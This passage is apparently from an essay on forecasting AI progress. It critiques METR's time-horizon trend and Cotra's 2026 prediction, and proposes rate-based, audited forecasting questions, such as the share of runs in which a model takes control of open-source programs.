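Long tasks are another weak point. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. Equal multiples of human time also do not always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This casts some doubt on the older part of the trend, but less on the recent part, because difficulty rises steadily with human time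 beyond 30 minutes.

A forecast by Ajeya Cotra shows how these problems can affect a well-specified prediction. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. METR soon estimated about 12 hours for the newly released Claude Opus 4.6. By March, she considered her forecast much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Because she had written down a date and a range, she could see early that the forecast might be wrong.

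Eight months later, the figure was 27 hours, close to Cotra's original forecast of 24. Doubling every 3.6 months from 12 hours in early March would have given about 60 hours by then. But the 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR changed its tasks in between, so it is hard to say whether her first forecast or her revision was better.

The trend also covers only some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks requiring judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

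In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's tests with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The comparison used the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had converted them to METR's scale from a different index of model ability, so part of the gap could be conversion error. If real work simply lagged behind the tests, a factor of 33 would be a delay of about 18 months at the current pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October, so the delay may be getting longer.

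METR's trend is therefore a better guide to some dangers than to others. Searching for memory errors is much like METR's tasks because a computer can check each result, so a forecaster could reasonably apply the trend almost directly. Breaking into a company is more like the messy work in Naam's comparison, since the attacker has to judge which passwords matter and whether anyone has noticed. For that kind of attack, a forecaster could reasonably allow a much wider range.

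### Questions that resolve on rates

A forecasting question can have a missing denominator of its own. Here is a poor one:

> Will an AI model find a critical flaw in a major operating system in 2027?

Suppose developers make 100,000 runs that year. If one run in 10,000 succeeds, the chance of at least one success is over 99.99%. Forecasters whose estimates of the success rate range from one in 10,000 to one in ten would all answer "almost certainly," so the outcome would not show who was right. The question also doesn't specify who decides whether a flaw is critical or how much human help is allowed.

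An improved question builds on Anthropic's test of April 2026, in which Claude Mythos Preview took full control of a program at about one in 700 entry points:

> An outside evaluator will run the public model ranked highest on a named index on June 1, 2027, once at each of 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. In what percentage of these runs will the model take full control of the program?

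Forecasters should give a median and a range instead of a yes or no. The resolution criteria should require the evaluator to choose the entry points and the budget for each run in January, count abandoned runs as failures, and confirm each success from its own logs. Publishing a hash of the list of entry points would prove the evaluator hadn't changed it, without letting developers train their models on it. The evaluator shouldn't replace the list with harder targets halfway through, or the answer will be as hard to interpret as Cotra's 24 hours.

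The number of runs matters because with too few, luck could decide the answer. At Mythos Preview's rate, 1,000 runs would have a 24% chance of producing no successes, while 7,000 would produce about ten. A percentage stops being informative near 100%, so a better question about an easier task might be when models will pass a given rate, or how much a success costs.

The evaluator must promise to publish whatever it finds. Suppose the answer depended instead on a developer's own report, and the developer would publish only a rate above 1%. If the question is void without a report, every forecaster should answer "above 1%," even those who think the model is poor. If nobody will promise to publish regardless of the result, the organizers can also ask forecasters whether the result will appear.

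The equivalent for real-world harm is an audited count. A forecaster could replace "Will criminals use chatbots more in 2027?" with "Of 1,000 accounts chosen at random from all those active in a given month, how many will an auditor judge to have been used for fraud?" If misuse is very rare, the auditor would need a much larger sample, or a separate sample of accounts that the company's monitor had flagged.
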